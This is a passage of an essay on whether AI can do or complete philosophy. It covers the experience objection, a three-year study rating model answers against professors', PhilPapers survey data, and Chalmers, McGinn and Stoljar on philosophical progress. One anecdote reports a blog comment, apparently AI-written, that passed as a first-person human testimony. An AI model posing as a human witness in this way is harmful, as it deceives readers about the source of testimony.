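Researchers could make the systems more independent by training them on different texts. For example, they could leave modern moral philosophy out of one system's training and see whether it still reaches similar conclusions. Disagreement is useful even when the systems aren't independent. If two systems give opposite answers about whether the researcher may hurt the pig, at least one answer rests on a mistake or the two rest on different ideas of what matters, so people have a reason to look at the arguments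 before acting on either.

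## Does philosophy require experience that AI lacks?

Every plan for training AI in philosophy relies at some point on people's intuitions about cases. People can judge whether a researcher should hurt a pig to spare a patient some pain partly because they have been in pain themselves. A language model learns from a great many descriptions of pain, but there is no good evidence that it has ever felt any.

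The capability objection is strongest here because it doesn't depend on AI being bad at reasoning. The idea is that some philosophical insight comes from feeling things, having a body, expecting to die or having something at stake. A system without these would miss the insight however well it reasoned. People who argue this way may mean any of three things:

- The concept claim: AI can't grasp concepts such as pain, beauty or obligation.
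- The evidence claim: AI has no intuitions or experiences of its own to contribute as evidence.
- The standpoint claim: AI has no life of its own to speak from, and its answers are worth less for that reason.

Someone could accept one of these and reject the others. An anthropologist who has spent years with a religious community may understand its concepts and know the evidence thoroughly, but can't speak as a believer.

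### Voices, crises and Epicurus

Kaufman's complaint that software can't help people understand what it cannot feel is partly about concepts and partly about evidence. He also argues from standpoint, comparing philosophy to literature in a piece on Leiter's blog. He says a philosopher's work expresses the author's history, outlook and voice as well as its subject, so it matters where the ideas come from and how the philosopher puts them. This fits Nietzsche well, but Gettier's three-page paper about Smith and his coins reveals little about Gettier's life, and epistemologists would have had to answer it even if it had been anonymous.

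Chiodo (2026), in *What AI philosophers lack*, imagines someone in an existential crisis who has to make a critical decision and worries about whether they can make it freely. They can turn to Daniel Dennett, to an expert on his work, or to the version of GPT-3 that Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained on his writings. Chiodo thinks we would choose Dennett over the expert because he can think originally about a new case. The model is about as unoriginal as the expert and never gets tired, but she thinks we would still prefer the expert because the expert has also had to make hard decisions and may even be in the same crisis. She concludes that sharing an experience can matter more than supplying information.

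Chiodo calls the bodily side of human life, including sensations and emotions, "aesthetic existence". She uses "meta-sensemaking" to mean living through something and then making sense of it by reflection. She thinks both matter because a general rule never fits a particular life perfectly, and someone who has lived through similar decisions can better adapt it.

That is plausible, but people's choice of adviser is a poor test of philosophical ability. Someone in a crisis might rather talk to a sister who went through the same thing than to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, but that preference wouldn't make her a better authority on free will.

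Chiodo also argues that the model's insights are random. A caged parrot might prompt someone to think about freedom, but the parrot knows nothing about what freedom means to humans. She thinks the same is true of the model, which answered a question about free will by remarking that one kind of freedom is the absence of physical constraint. The comparison underrates the model because its answer, unlike the parrot's behavior, depended on the question. The answer fit well enough that 11 of the 25 experts took it for Dennett's, while only 8 picked his real answer. Chiodo adds that Dennett could draw on art, theology and other philosophers, whereas the model had only his 15 books and 269 articles. But GPT-3 had learned from a huge range of other text before being trained on Dennett.

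Laas makes a more modest argument in *filosoofia automatiseerimisest* ("On automating philosophy"), a November 2026 commentary for Estonian radio. He suggests that the meaning of life seems to trouble mainly creatures like us, who have bodies and die. If ChatGPT writes that the meaning of life is pleasure, it is producing words based on patterns in its training data, whereas Epicurus would be drawing on the life of someone similar to the reader, which gives the reader some hope that the answer will help in practice. Davies (2025) similarly argues that mortality shapes human reason, and recalls that Plato described philosophy as practice for dying.

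Laas limits his argument to some questions, and if two people are similar, that is evidence that what helped one will help the other. But the Stoics were as mortal as Epicurus and rejected his view that pleasure is the goal of life, so a reader can't use shared mortality to decide which of them to believe. It would help to know how the lives of many Epicureans and Stoics went. A model trained on thousands of diaries and letters might be a better guide to this than either school's founder.

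The standpoint claim is right that authorship matters much more for testimony than for argument, as an exchange under Kaufman's post shows. A commenter who posts as Roger of Invisible America wrote that "a machine with nothing to live for" can't supply first-person experience from within. Another commenter ran the comment through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified all of it as AI-generated. Roger neither confirmed nor denied this, but replied that AI authorship wouldn't make a single sentence false. Detectors make mistakes, and Roger is right that the argument is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. But if an AI did write the comment, readers who took it as a report from someone with something to live for were mistaken.

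### Could someone who has never felt pain discover that it is bad?

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson described Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she comes out and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something. Jackson concluded that the physical facts aren't all the facts. *Can Neuroscientists Test a New Physicalist Mind/Body View* replies that knowing what red looks like could itself be a kind of physical knowledge. The two sides can both assume that Mary couldn't learn what red looks like by studying, and that assumption matters more here than their dispute.

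In *Feeling pain for the very first time*, Kahane (2010) similarly argues that someone who feels pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge, meaning knowledge about what is good or bad or what there is reason to do.

Suppose Nora has never felt pain or anything else unpleasant, and nobody has ever told her that pain is bad. Real people who can't feel pain may still get sad or seasick and could work out a lot by analogy, so Nora is more like a language model than they are. She watches people pull their hands away from hot stoves and sees a man give up a week's wages to have a tooth out. She can work out that people in pain want it to stop, and roughly how much. She also notices that pain keeps people from injuring themselves, so she might decide that it is good.

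Whether she could discover that pain is bad depends on what makes it bad. If it is bad because people dislike it, she could work this out from her observations and only one further principle, that it is bad for people to be in a state they badly want to escape. If it is bad because of how it feels, she has observed the effects of pain but never the feeling that makes it bad.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Pain for Ethicists* reports that the scientific literature contains numerous cases of patients who feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. If their pain isn't bad for them, this seems to support the view that other people's pain is bad only because they dislike it. Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, argues that this conclusion doesn't follow, and that the badness could still come from how pain feels. These patients may be missing part of the usual feeling.

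Nora could follow this debate. She could read the patients' reports, notice that the sensation and the unpleasantness can occur separately, and catch a bad inference that everyone else had missed, which might even be an original advance. But if Kahane is right that the feeling matters, Nora couldn't have been the first to find out that pain is bad, and she can't check the claim against her own experience.

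### Learning about pain from other people

Bentham's Bulldog considers the worry that an AI that feels neither pleasure nor pain might not recognize that pleasure is desirable and pain isn't. The blogger replies that AI is trained on human writing and will probably acquire human intuitions from it. Current models already classify pointless, intense pain as bad.

This is a good answer to the fear that AI will get pain badly wrong, but the model has learned from others that pain is bad. To test whether it could discover this itself, researchers would have to remove every statement that pain is bad from its training text, along with every mention of cruelty, mercy or relief, which would exclude most literature.

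People often learn about experience from others. Most people who believe that kidney stones are agonising have never had one. But a model that relies entirely on other people's reports has two handicaps. Its agreement with those reports adds almost nothing to the evidence, because it was trained on them. It is also limited to what people have written down. If a philosopher claims that boredom is a mild form of suffering, a human reader can check the claim against their own boredom, while a model has only existing descriptions of boredom to go on. Similarly, a model can predict whether people will find a new painting beautiful, but it can't report finding the painting beautiful itself.

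The evidence claim is true of today's models, as far as anyone can tell, but it is a weaker objection than it seems. A philosopher can build a theory on other people's experiences, just as a historian who has never had the plague can write about the Black Death. Kaufman could answer that the historian has at least been ill and frightened.

The claim about concepts is harder to defend. Masi (2026) argues that language models lack true semantic understanding, and mentions their trouble with common sense and abstract thinking. The point about abstract thinking is weak evidence now that Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

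The Harvard researcher David Weinberger makes an argument that doesn't depend on AI performing poorly. According to *Vì sao AI thông minh nhưng có thể không có ý thức?* ("Why is AI intelligent but perhaps not conscious?"), he follows Martin Heidegger in holding that things have meaning for people because of their needs and plans. An empty jar can be a cup to someone who is thirsty and a flowerpot to someone with a plant. A chatbot has no thirst or plants, but it can work out what a thirsty person would do with the jar, and philosophers mostly need concepts for this kind of reasoning. If grasping the concept of pain means being able to reason with it, models can do that to a considerable extent. If it means having been in pain, Nora doesn't grasp it either, and the concept claim adds little to the evidence claim.

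### Which topics need feeling?

Bentham's Bulldog points out that philosophy is mostly a priori, meaning that people do it by reasoning and don't need new observations. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, is an example. An open box contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor, who is right 90% of the time, predicted that the player would take only the closed box. Otherwise it is empty. The player may take the closed box or both. Given each choice, the average winnings are

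$$0.9 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 900{,}000 \quad\text{(closed box only)},$$

$$0.9 \times 1{,}000 + 0.1 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 101{,}000 \quad\text{(both)}.$$

This seems to favour taking only the closed box. But the predictor has already filled it or left it empty, and in either case taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Philosophers disagree about which argument is right. An AI that had never wanted anything could follow both, as long as it accepted that the player wants more money.

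A commenter on Leiter's blog made a similar point against Kaufman, whose description of philosophy seemed to leave out formal work. The commenter wrote that logic and parts of metaphysics are about proving things, although interpreting the results is softer. Laas describes a recent book in which Vervoort, who studied causes in neuron diagrams, recommends that AI start with smaller problems than the meaning of life, such as causation and free will. Vervoort wants a theory of causation that fits everyday judgements, science and the intuition that people are responsible for what they freely choose. He expects language models to do more and more of the work of building such theories. But the intuition about responsibility may depend on feeling, if blaming people partly means resenting what they did.

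Here is a rough guide to where feeling might matter:

| Topic | What feeling might contribute |
|---|---|
| Logic, formal decision theory | Nothing obvious |
| Causation | Very little, since people can easily write down their judgements about cases |
| Free will | The experience of choosing, and perhaps guilt and resentment |
| Ethics | First-hand evidence of what is good or bad for someone |
| Consciousness | Much of the evidence |
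| Beauty | A response to works that nobody has described yet |
| The meaning of life | Evidence, and a situation in common with the reader |

Even in ethics, a lot of the work begins after everyone has agreed that pain is bad. To decide whether a researcher may hurt a pig to help a human patient, people have to compare the patient's pain with the pig's, and no philosopher has felt a pig's pain. Having felt human pain may help philosophers imagine the pig's, or it may only make them favour the patient.

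### Could people build an AI that feels?

Bentham's Bulldog has another reply. If some philosophical questions take consciousness to answer, people should build conscious AI and have it answer them.

Nobody knows whether AI can be conscious. Slow Boring's *Nobody knows what they're talking about on A.I. consciousness* explains functionalism, roughly the view that the mind is what it does. If functionalism is correct, a silicon system that did everything a human mind does would be conscious in the same sense. According to the essay, current models don't quite qualify, largely because their memory works differently from a human's. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, considers consciousness more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Belrose (2026), who used to research how AI models work on the inside, goes further in *AIs are not people* and thinks they can never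 be conscious, because people can copy software, reset it and run it again, while a living thing can't return to an earlier state. An engineer could give an AI something to lose by deleting its backups, but Belrose would presumably answer that it was still the kind of thing people can copy.

Even a conscious AI would have to suffer to learn from experience that pain is bad, and anyone who already believes that pain is bad has a reason not to make it suffer. Its builders would also struggle to tell whether it was conscious or in pain. A mathematician who works in AI noted on Leiter's blog that companies train their models to deny being conscious, and that it would be very easy to create one that insists that it is. A model trained on many human complaints about pain can produce a convincing complaint without being in pain.

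A standpoint might be easier to build than a feeling. Aeon's *If we hope to build artificial souls, where should we start?* distinguishes intelligence, consciousness and personhood. Following Kant and Hegel, the essay holds that freedom is what makes humans special, and proposes to analyse freedom into its parts so that people might recreate it in machines. Chiodo also appeals to Kant but draws the opposite conclusion. Kant thought that an autonomous being gives itself laws, and he contrasted this with the "freedom" of a turnspit, a device that roasts meat by itself once someone has wound it up. Chiodo likens AI to the turnspit, partly because the Greek word behind "automation" is related to words for chance, but the history of a word is poor evidence about software.

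The philosophers whom Ye and colleagues interviewed in 2024 complained that models had no stable views. Later systems might keep commitments for years and revise them for reasons, which would give them a standpoint of a sort. In the discussion of Kaufman's post, Jimenez-Cordero suggested that if philosophy expresses the human condition, AI may be unable to do it for us but could start doing it for itself. AI's own philosophy might be fascinating to read, but it wouldn't give Laas what he wants from Epicurus.

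### Sixteen philosophers over three years

The longitudinal study by Meng and colleagues set opinions like these beside blind ratings. In 2023 they recruited 16 Chinese-speaking participants through social media, of whom four were professors and nine were students. Each year the participants gave an interview and then submitted questions that they thought would best distinguish humans from AI. Eleven philosophy professors from outside this group each answered one question, and an OpenAI model answered them all. The participants then rated the unlabelled answers from 1 to 5 for six qualities, using a rubric they had designed together. These were the average scores:

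| Year | Model | AI answers | Professors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the AI scored higher on all six qualities. Its lead was largest for coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 to 3.6). It scored 4.1 to 3.7 on philosophical depth.

In the 2023 interviews, a professor of aesthetics called ChatGPT a sophisticated parrot. In 2025, one participant said AI handled formal logic better than some students, but a professor of metaphysics said it has no real philosophical problems. The professor said AI can analyse Kant's "thing-in-itself", reality as it is apart from human experience, but can't feel cut off from that reality when life goes badly. Another participant said AI doesn't feel the "pressure" of an argument. In the published version, which Weinberg quotes, the researchers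 conclude that participants "sharpened the boundaries" around genuine philosophy as they recognised AI's formal competence.

Weinberg's suspicion of goalpost-moving is easy to share. The participants chose the questions and the qualities to be rated, and the AI then scored higher than the professors on every quality. One participant had said in 2024 that the AI's apparent syntheses only combined concepts that often appear together, yet a year later the group rated its answers as slightly more original than the professors'. Prejudice against AI could explain some of the difference, because participants knew they were discussing AI in the interviews but rated the answers without labels. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found that people rate creative writing lower when they believe that AI wrote it or helped, because it seems less authentic.

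On the researchers' more charitable reading, the participants learned something about philosophy. A teacher who finds that students can pass an exam by memorising the answers has good reason to change it, and the participants may likewise have realised that they cared about more than the quality of the text. But an exam is fair only if somebody could pass it. One participant wanted AI to question the premises of a problem instead of working within them, which a model could do or fail to do. No written answer could show that its author feels cut off from the thing-in-itself, and some good human philosophers have probably never felt this either.

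The researchers call the mismatch "a failure of expectation calibration", meaning that participants didn't update their beliefs as the AI improved. This is a bit unfair, because each year's interviews came before the ratings. When the participants were interviewed in 2025, they hadn't yet seen GPT-4.5's answers, and in the previous ratings GPT-4 was still slightly behind the professors. The ratings are evidence that AI answers can seem deep or original to people trained in philosophy, but they have no bearing on whether the AI has a standpoint.

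Even the result about quality needs some caution. The preprint gives no margins of error or significance tests, and its text and table give different numbers of dropouts. With only 11 human answers a year, a few careless ones would lower the average noticeably. Participants received 40 yuan a year, less than $6, so the professors had little reason to polish their answers. Many of the raters were students, who may have rewarded clear textbook prose.

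GPT-4.5 is also well behind the models of late 2026, which would probably score higher. But the ratings covered single answers, not live debate, so they don't show whether a model would concede when faced with a good objection. One sample question was to describe what pain feels like and then say whether the description had captured it. The scores for that question would have been especially useful, but Meng and colleagues report only averages across all questions.

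## Can philosophy be finished by anyone?

According to the open-endedness objection, neither people nor machines can complete philosophy, because nobody can settle its main questions. Philosophers have bodies, feelings and a good deal at stake in how they live, and they still disagree about whether people have free will. Giving AI everything that humans have might therefore not be enough for it to complete philosophy.

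The best evidence of how much philosophers disagree comes from the PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and again in 2020. The 2009 survey put 30 questions to philosophers at 99 leading departments, most of them in the analytic tradition common in English-speaking countries. The 2020 survey was larger, but Bourget and Chalmers made a separate comparison using only departments like those in the first one. These are the shares who accepted or leaned towards the most popular answer to four of the questions:

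| Question | Most popular answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free will | Compatibilism: people can be free even if earlier events determine what they do | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| God | Atheism | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Mind | Physicalism: the mind is physical | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Status of ethics | Moral realism: there are moral facts | 56.4% | 59.9% |

All four majorities grew, but only by 0.9 to 3.7 points in eleven years. Part of the growth could be due to a change in who replied, since the response rate fell from 47% to 27%. Support for the most popular general theory of ethics, deontology (roughly, that people have duties they shouldn't break even for better results), fell from 25.9% to 22.5%.

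A bigger majority does not necessarily bring much more agreement. Besides compatibilism, the survey offered two answers about free will: that people have it but could not if determinism were true, and that they don't have it. Suppose that two philosophers who each chose one of the three answers meet at random. The chance that they agree is the sum of the squares of the three shares:

$$0.695^2 + 0.161^2 + 0.144^2 \approx 0.53 \quad\text{(2009)},$$

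$$0.734^2 + 0.150^2 + 0.117^2 \approx 0.57 \quad\text{(2020)}.$$

Whether a question is settled depends on well-informed inquirers, who are not always easy to identify. Among the philosophers who took a side about God in 2020, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 17% of the other philosophers. The specialists know the arguments best, but many may have chosen the subject because they already believed in God.

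### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, accepts that philosophy makes progress but argues that it makes less than the hard sciences:

1. Philosophers have not shown large convergence on the big questions of their subject.
2. If they haven't converged on any answers to this extent, they haven't converged on the true answers to this extent either.
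3. So philosophers have not shown large convergence on the true answers.

Convergence is an increase in agreement over some period, and it is large if it matches the increase in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period. Chalmers measures it on the questions that people considered big at the start of the period. Questions count as big partly because people disagree about them, so today's big questions would look unsettled in any field.

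There were no PhilPapers surveys in 1809 or 1909, so Chalmers supports the first premise by comparing philosophy with mathematics. In 1900 David Hilbert listed 23 important mathematical problems. When Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912).

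Chalmers thinks philosophers' disagreements persist most immediately because philosophers can usually deny a premise of an argument without serious consequences. For example, one philosopher argues that nobody is responsible for anything, because causes from before people's birth determine everything they do and nobody is responsible for what such causes produce. Another is more confident that murderers are responsible than that the second premise is true, and so rejects it. A physicist who rejected a well-replicated observation for a similar reason would lose the respect of colleagues, but the philosopher won't. Arguments therefore tend to make philosophers' disagreements more sophisticated without ending them.

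More work of the same kind may not finish philosophy. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) points out that philosophers have adopted a scientific model of research and greatly increased their output over the long term, but have not converged on the big questions. If AI only multiplied the number of competent papers, we would have little reason to expect a different result. Whether it could do better depends on why philosophical premises are so easy to deny, which Chalmers thinks nobody has completely explained.

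### Minds of the wrong kind

In *Problems in Philosophy*, Colin McGinn (1993) hypothesizes that many philosophical questions, such as how the brain produces consciousness, are mysteries for humans. He calls a question a problem for a creature that could in principle answer it, and a mystery if it is an equally ordinary question about nature but the creature's mind isn't equipped to answer it. A problem for one species can therefore be a mystery for another.

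He illustrates this with a race of intelligent beings who can't conceive of empty space inside an object. They see that objects come apart and that some can be squeezed, and they wonder how this is possible. Suppose the only correct explanation is that objects consist of atoms with gaps between them. The beings can't form this thought, so they find the question profound, and some might suspect a miracle, although to humans it is elementary physics.

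In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn suggests a biological reason for such limits. Mental abilities use energy, so evolution provides the ones that animals need to survive, not those that would merely be nice to have. But humans didn't need advanced mathematics to survive either, and they do it quite well. McGinn allows that some knowledge comes as a by-product of useful abilities, so his biological argument can't show by itself that philosophy is out of reach.

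The philosopher Peter van Inwagen also thinks people aren't clever enough for philosophy. He argues that humans can't be far above the level of intelligence it requires, or they would have made more progress. It would be a coincidence if they were only just at that level, so they are probably below it. Chalmers replies that a coincidence of this kind has already happened, because humans seem to be only just clever enough for a vast range of questions in science and mathematics. Philosophical questions may or may not be in that range.

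If McGinn is right, AI might be able to solve philosophical problems that humans can't, since a different mind might not have the same limits. Chalmers mentions the possibility that people could build machines more intelligent than themselves, which would build still more intelligent ones and finally answer the big questions. IEET's *Transhumanism and Philosophy* suggests that a superintelligence might have concepts that are permanently unavailable to humans.

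But language models learn from human writing. The writings of McGinn's beings would never mention gaps inside objects, so a model trained on them would have to invent the idea. It might succeed, because it would have the beings' measurements and might not share the quirk in their minds.

Beings that cannot grasp the answer to a philosophical question might still be able to use it. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) argues that McGinn conflates two senses of "understanding", and that people could represent the correct answer to a question without being able to grasp it psychologically. For example, nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but it is easy to work out that it has $2^4 = 16$ corners.

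McGinn asks readers to take his hypothesis seriously, not to believe it. It is hard to test because a question that humans can never answer looks the same as one they haven't answered yet. He treats ethical and political questions separately because he thinks no scientific theory could be the right kind of answer to them. Even a mind that fully understood consciousness, for example, might be unable to settle whether experiments on pigs are acceptable.

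### Confusions about language

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that philosophical problems arise when people misunderstand how their language works. In the preface to his *Tractatus* (1921), he wrote that he believed he had essentially solved them. He later rejected much of the book, but still held that philosophers should clear up confusions instead of building theories.

William James had earlier described a dispute that fits this view well. A man walks round a tree with a squirrel on its trunk, and the squirrel keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west. He doesn't if it means being in front of it, then beside it and then behind it, since the squirrel's belly always faces him. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left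 to argue about.

Chalmers agrees that verbal disputes are common in philosophy and thinks many debates about free will are partly verbal. One person may call an action free if the agent wanted to do it and nobody forced them. Another may call it free only if the agent could have acted differently with exactly the same past. They could agree on all the facts and disagree only about the word "free". But once they clear this up, they might still disagree about whether the less demanding kind of freedom is enough for someone to deserve blame. Chalmers finds the verbal explanation quite implausible for the mind–body problem and for many questions about what people ought to do.

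If Wittgenstein was right, AI should be able to do most of what philosophy requires. Language models are already good at clarifying text, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make them better at it. The work might still never end, because each new generation can fall into the same confusions and need help getting out of them. Philosophers can also disagree about whether a dispute is merely verbal. Chalmers, for example, would not be satisfied by a model that responded to the problem of consciousness by listing five meanings of "consciousness".

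### Two careful thinkers

Perhaps philosophers disagree because they start from different views and good reasoning doesn't lead them to agree. Many of them, especially in ethics, use a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They compare general principles with their judgements about particular cases and adjust whichever seems less secure, until the principles and judgements are consistent.

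Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. In the full 2020 survey, 63% of philosophers were in favour of diverting the trolley and only 22% of pushing the man. Anyone who wants to divert the trolley but not push the man has a difficulty, because these three claims can't all be true:

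- It is right to divert the trolley.
- It is wrong to push the man.
- There is no morally important difference between the two cases.

Dora and Emil find all three plausible. They rate how sure they are of each, out of 10:

| Claim | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting is right | 9 | 9 |
| Pushing is wrong | 6 | 9 |
| No important difference | 8 | 5 |

Each of them gives up the claim they are least sure of. Dora decides it is right to push the man and adopts the principle that people should save as many lives as they can. A friend then asks whether a surgeon may kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Dora is certain this is wrong, so she adds an exception for acts that would make people afraid to use institutions they depend on, such as hospitals.

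Emil looks for a difference between the cases and decides that pushing uses the man as a tool, while the death on the side track is only a side effect. The friend asks about a side track that loops back towards the five, so that the trolley will kill them unless the one person's body stops it. Emil had thought that diverting the trolley would be right here too, but he wasn't very sure. He changes his mind about this case and keeps his principle.

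Both have reached a consistent view without making a mistake in reasoning, but they now disagree about the footbridge. Greater intelligence would let them consider thousands more cases, but it wouldn't necessarily lead them to agree, because each would resolve every new conflict using their own ratings. Chalmers quotes Rawls's account of the philosopher Burton Dreben, who thought that philosophers ultimately rely on different "data" and that no argument can end the standoff.

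An AI would get its own starting points from its training. If they resembled Dora's, it would presumably end up agreeing with her, and Emil could reasonably ask why he should care.

More intelligence may still help, though, because some starting points have bad causes. Among the philosophers who took a side in 2020, about 78% or 89% favoured diverting the trolley, depending on which of the two trolley questions they answered first. The order of the questions is morally irrelevant, so some of the disagreement is probably noise, and AI could help people find more of it. If Emil learned that he objected to pushing the man only because it involves touching him, he might lower his rating from 9 to 4 and agree with Dora.

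Chalmers has also argued that someone who knew all the fundamental empirical truths and reasoned ideally could work out every other truth, including the philosophical ones. If so, and if there is a true answer about the footbridge, Dora and Emil can't both be ideal reasoners with complete information. But Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that ethics contains no objective truths. On that view, there may be no objective answer for even ideal reasoners to converge on.

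### New questions about old topics

If AI overcame all these obstacles and answered every question on the survey, philosophers would probably think of others. Daniel Stoljar's essay *Philosophy* (Oxford University Press, 2018) distinguishes the topics of philosophy from the questions people ask about them. The relation between mind and body has been a topic for centuries, but many current questions about it draw on computer science and biology, so nobody could have asked them in Descartes's time. Philosophy Now's *Is Progress Possible In Philosophy* argues that new knowledge from outside philosophy creates tensions that existing philosophical ideas can't resolve, and that philosophy's own history gives philosophers more to think about.

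AI has already added to the list of philosophical questions. A mathematician commenting on Leiter's blog asked what will happen when an AI announces that it wants to join a labour union, a question nobody needed to answer in 1909. More capable AI would probably make more discoveries and raise new questions faster.

A steady supply of new questions doesn't prevent anyone from settling the old ones. Stoljar thinks philosophers have settled a reasonable number, and that people overlook this because they mistake a new question for an old one on the same topic.

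### Problems that philosophers have solved

Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, begins with the mind–body problem as Descartes posed it. Stoljar analyses it as a conflict between three claims:

- Every truth is about extension (roughly, the geometry of things in space) or depends entirely on such truths.
- Truths about thought are not of this kind.
- There are truths about thought.

Descartes believed that matter is just extension, so he took materialism to be the claim that everything is just extension. He rejected that claim and concluded that thought isn't material. After his death, philosophers and scientists came to agree that matter is something that fills space. On this view, even a rock is more than extension, so the fact that the claim is false gives no reason to think that the mind is anything other than matter. Stoljar therefore counts Descartes's problem as solved.

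His other main example is David Hume's problem of induction. The problem is whether observing only green emeralds makes it rational to believe that all emeralds are green. On Stoljar's reading, Hume said no because he assumed that a conclusion is reasonable only if it follows from the evidence with logical certainty. Philosophers now generally reject this assumption, since evidence can support a conclusion by making it probable enough.

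Stoljar calls both of these "boundary problems". Someone proposes a limit on what can be true or reasonable, something seems to lie beyond the limit, and philosophers eventually solve the problem by giving up the limit. The essay for Oxford University Press adds a case from 1960, when W. V. O. Quine asked how words can have meanings if behaviour must determine what they mean but doesn't. Philosophers and cognitive scientists now agree that behaviour need not determine what words mean.

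Critics can object that every solution leads to another problem. Stoljar replies that this happens in all fields. A historian who shows that the First World War caused the Second has made progress, even though people will then ask what caused the First. Others complain that philosophers only find out what is false. He answers that when three claims conflict, any solution has to reject at least one of them.

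Slezak (2018), in an article also called *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, responds that some controversies about the mind have remained essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century. How much progress there has been depends largely on how one counts questions. Hardly anyone now believes that matter is extension, so whether Descartes's argument succeeds as he stated it is close to settled. Whether the mind is physical remains unsettled, with support for physicalism at 57%. Similarly, showing that Hume had a bad reason for doubting that the next emerald will be green doesn't explain why it should be. Stoljar and Chalmers could agree about nearly all of this history, so their disagreement may be partly verbal.

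### Questions that left philosophy

The commenter on Leiter's blog who answered Kaufman with the examples of atoms and motion attributes the apparent lack of a "pile of truths" to a selection effect, since answered questions tend to leave philosophy. The commenter also cites the question of whether the complexity of living things requires a designer. Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection explained how that complexity could arise without one, and the question now belongs mostly to biology. If philosophers started with 100 questions, and 60 were answered and moved to the sciences, they would still disagree about all of the remaining 40.

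The same commenter thinks philosophy deserves some credit for moral conclusions such as the rejection of slavery. Another commenter doubts that philosophers were responsible and warns that a moral consensus can collapse quickly.

McGinn, in *The Death of Philosophy*, finds it hard to believe that a discovery could resolve a longstanding philosophical problem. The question of whether matter consists of atoms seems to be a clear counterexample, unless he would deny that it was ever philosophical. Kaufman's claim that no significant subject has escaped endless disagreement is therefore too strong. But Chalmers points out that new sciences often leave the biggest questions to philosophy. Psychologists, for instance, have learned a great deal since their subject separated from philosophy, but haven't settled how the mind relates to the body. The selection effect also doesn't explain why some questions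 leave philosophy and others stay.

AI that is good at science could help most with questions that depend on undiscovered facts. It might, for example, work out exactly which brain activity accompanies pain. Philosophers would need a further premise to conclude that pain *is* that activity, and dualists would probably deny that premise.

### Knowing what each position costs

Jimenez-Cordero takes a middle position between Kaufman and the optimists, holding that philosophers accumulate results about arguments, such as which formulations of a theory fail and what its defenders must accept to save it. Jimenez-Cordero describes this as a better understanding of what people don't know, and sees something similar in some of Plato's dialogues.

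Dora and Emil have knowledge of this kind. They agree that their three claims can't all be true. They can also agree that someone who accepts pushing the man has to accept an act that most people find appalling, and that someone who sees a difference between the cases has to say what it is and apply it to the looping track. Chalmers says that philosophers often come to agree on negative claims and on claims of the form "if this, then that". In Daily Nous' *Progress & New Ideas in Philosophy*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew accepts that philosophy has no undisputed foundational premises and establishes few unconditional facts, but still thinks it makes progress.

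AI is well suited to this work because there is so much of it. The 2020 survey had 40 main questions. If each had only two possible answers, there would be $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations of views. An AI could search for combinations that contain a hidden conflict and find the smallest change that would remove it.

People would still argue about parts of the map. Van Inwagen and Chalmers both say philosophers agree that the justified-true-belief analysis of knowledge fails. Yet 24% of those who answered a 2020 survey question about the analysis of knowledge accepted that analysis or leaned towards it. Some of them may think Smith isn't justified in his belief about the ten coins.

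The map would also keep growing. When critics refute one version of a theory, its defenders usually produce a subtler one. Chalmers compares the surviving views to the Mandelbrot set, a mathematical shape with intricate detail at every magnification. AI could map any part of philosophy as finely as anyone wanted, but there would always be more detail to add.

### What could be complete?

Philosophical questions probably differ in how far anyone could take them:

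| What the question depends on | Example | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Are Gödel's 1970 axioms consistent? | Already settled: they aren't |
| Undiscovered facts | Does the complexity of life require a designer? | Science can settle it |
| An ambiguous word | Does the man go round the squirrel? | Clarification can remove it |
| Concepts that humans lack | Perhaps how the brain produces consciousness | A different kind of mind might settle it |
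| How to weigh conflicting judgements | Is it right to push the man? | People may only be able to map it |

Many questions belong in more than one row. Whether people have free will depends partly on physics, partly on what "free" means, and partly on when people deserve blame. AI might help settle the physics and clarify what "free" means. The dispute about blame would then be easier to see but could remain open.

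A single question can be called complete once people settle it and stop debating it. A whole field can also be complete if its limits are narrow enough. Aristotle's theory of the syllogism, for example, covers only arguments with two premises in certain fixed forms. There are 256 possible forms, and logicians know which of them are valid. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1787 that logic had not advanced since Aristotle and seemed to be complete. This was more or less true of syllogisms, but not of logic as a whole. In 1879 Gottlob Frege published a much more powerful system, which could handle arguments that Aristotle's could not.

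Philosophy as a whole can't be completed as long as new knowledge keeps raising new questions, but the same is true of physics and history. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophical Methodology* (2025) describes anti-exceptionalism, the view that philosophy is a standard discipline with standard goals and methods and a reasonable expectation of success.

An AI would have done most of what people mean by completing philosophy if it settled whether people have free will, how consciousness arises and what makes actions right, even if philosophers then raised new questions. The question of what makes actions right seems the least likely of the three to be settled, because more intelligence may not be what people need to agree on it.

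## If an AI had the answer, could we take its word for it?

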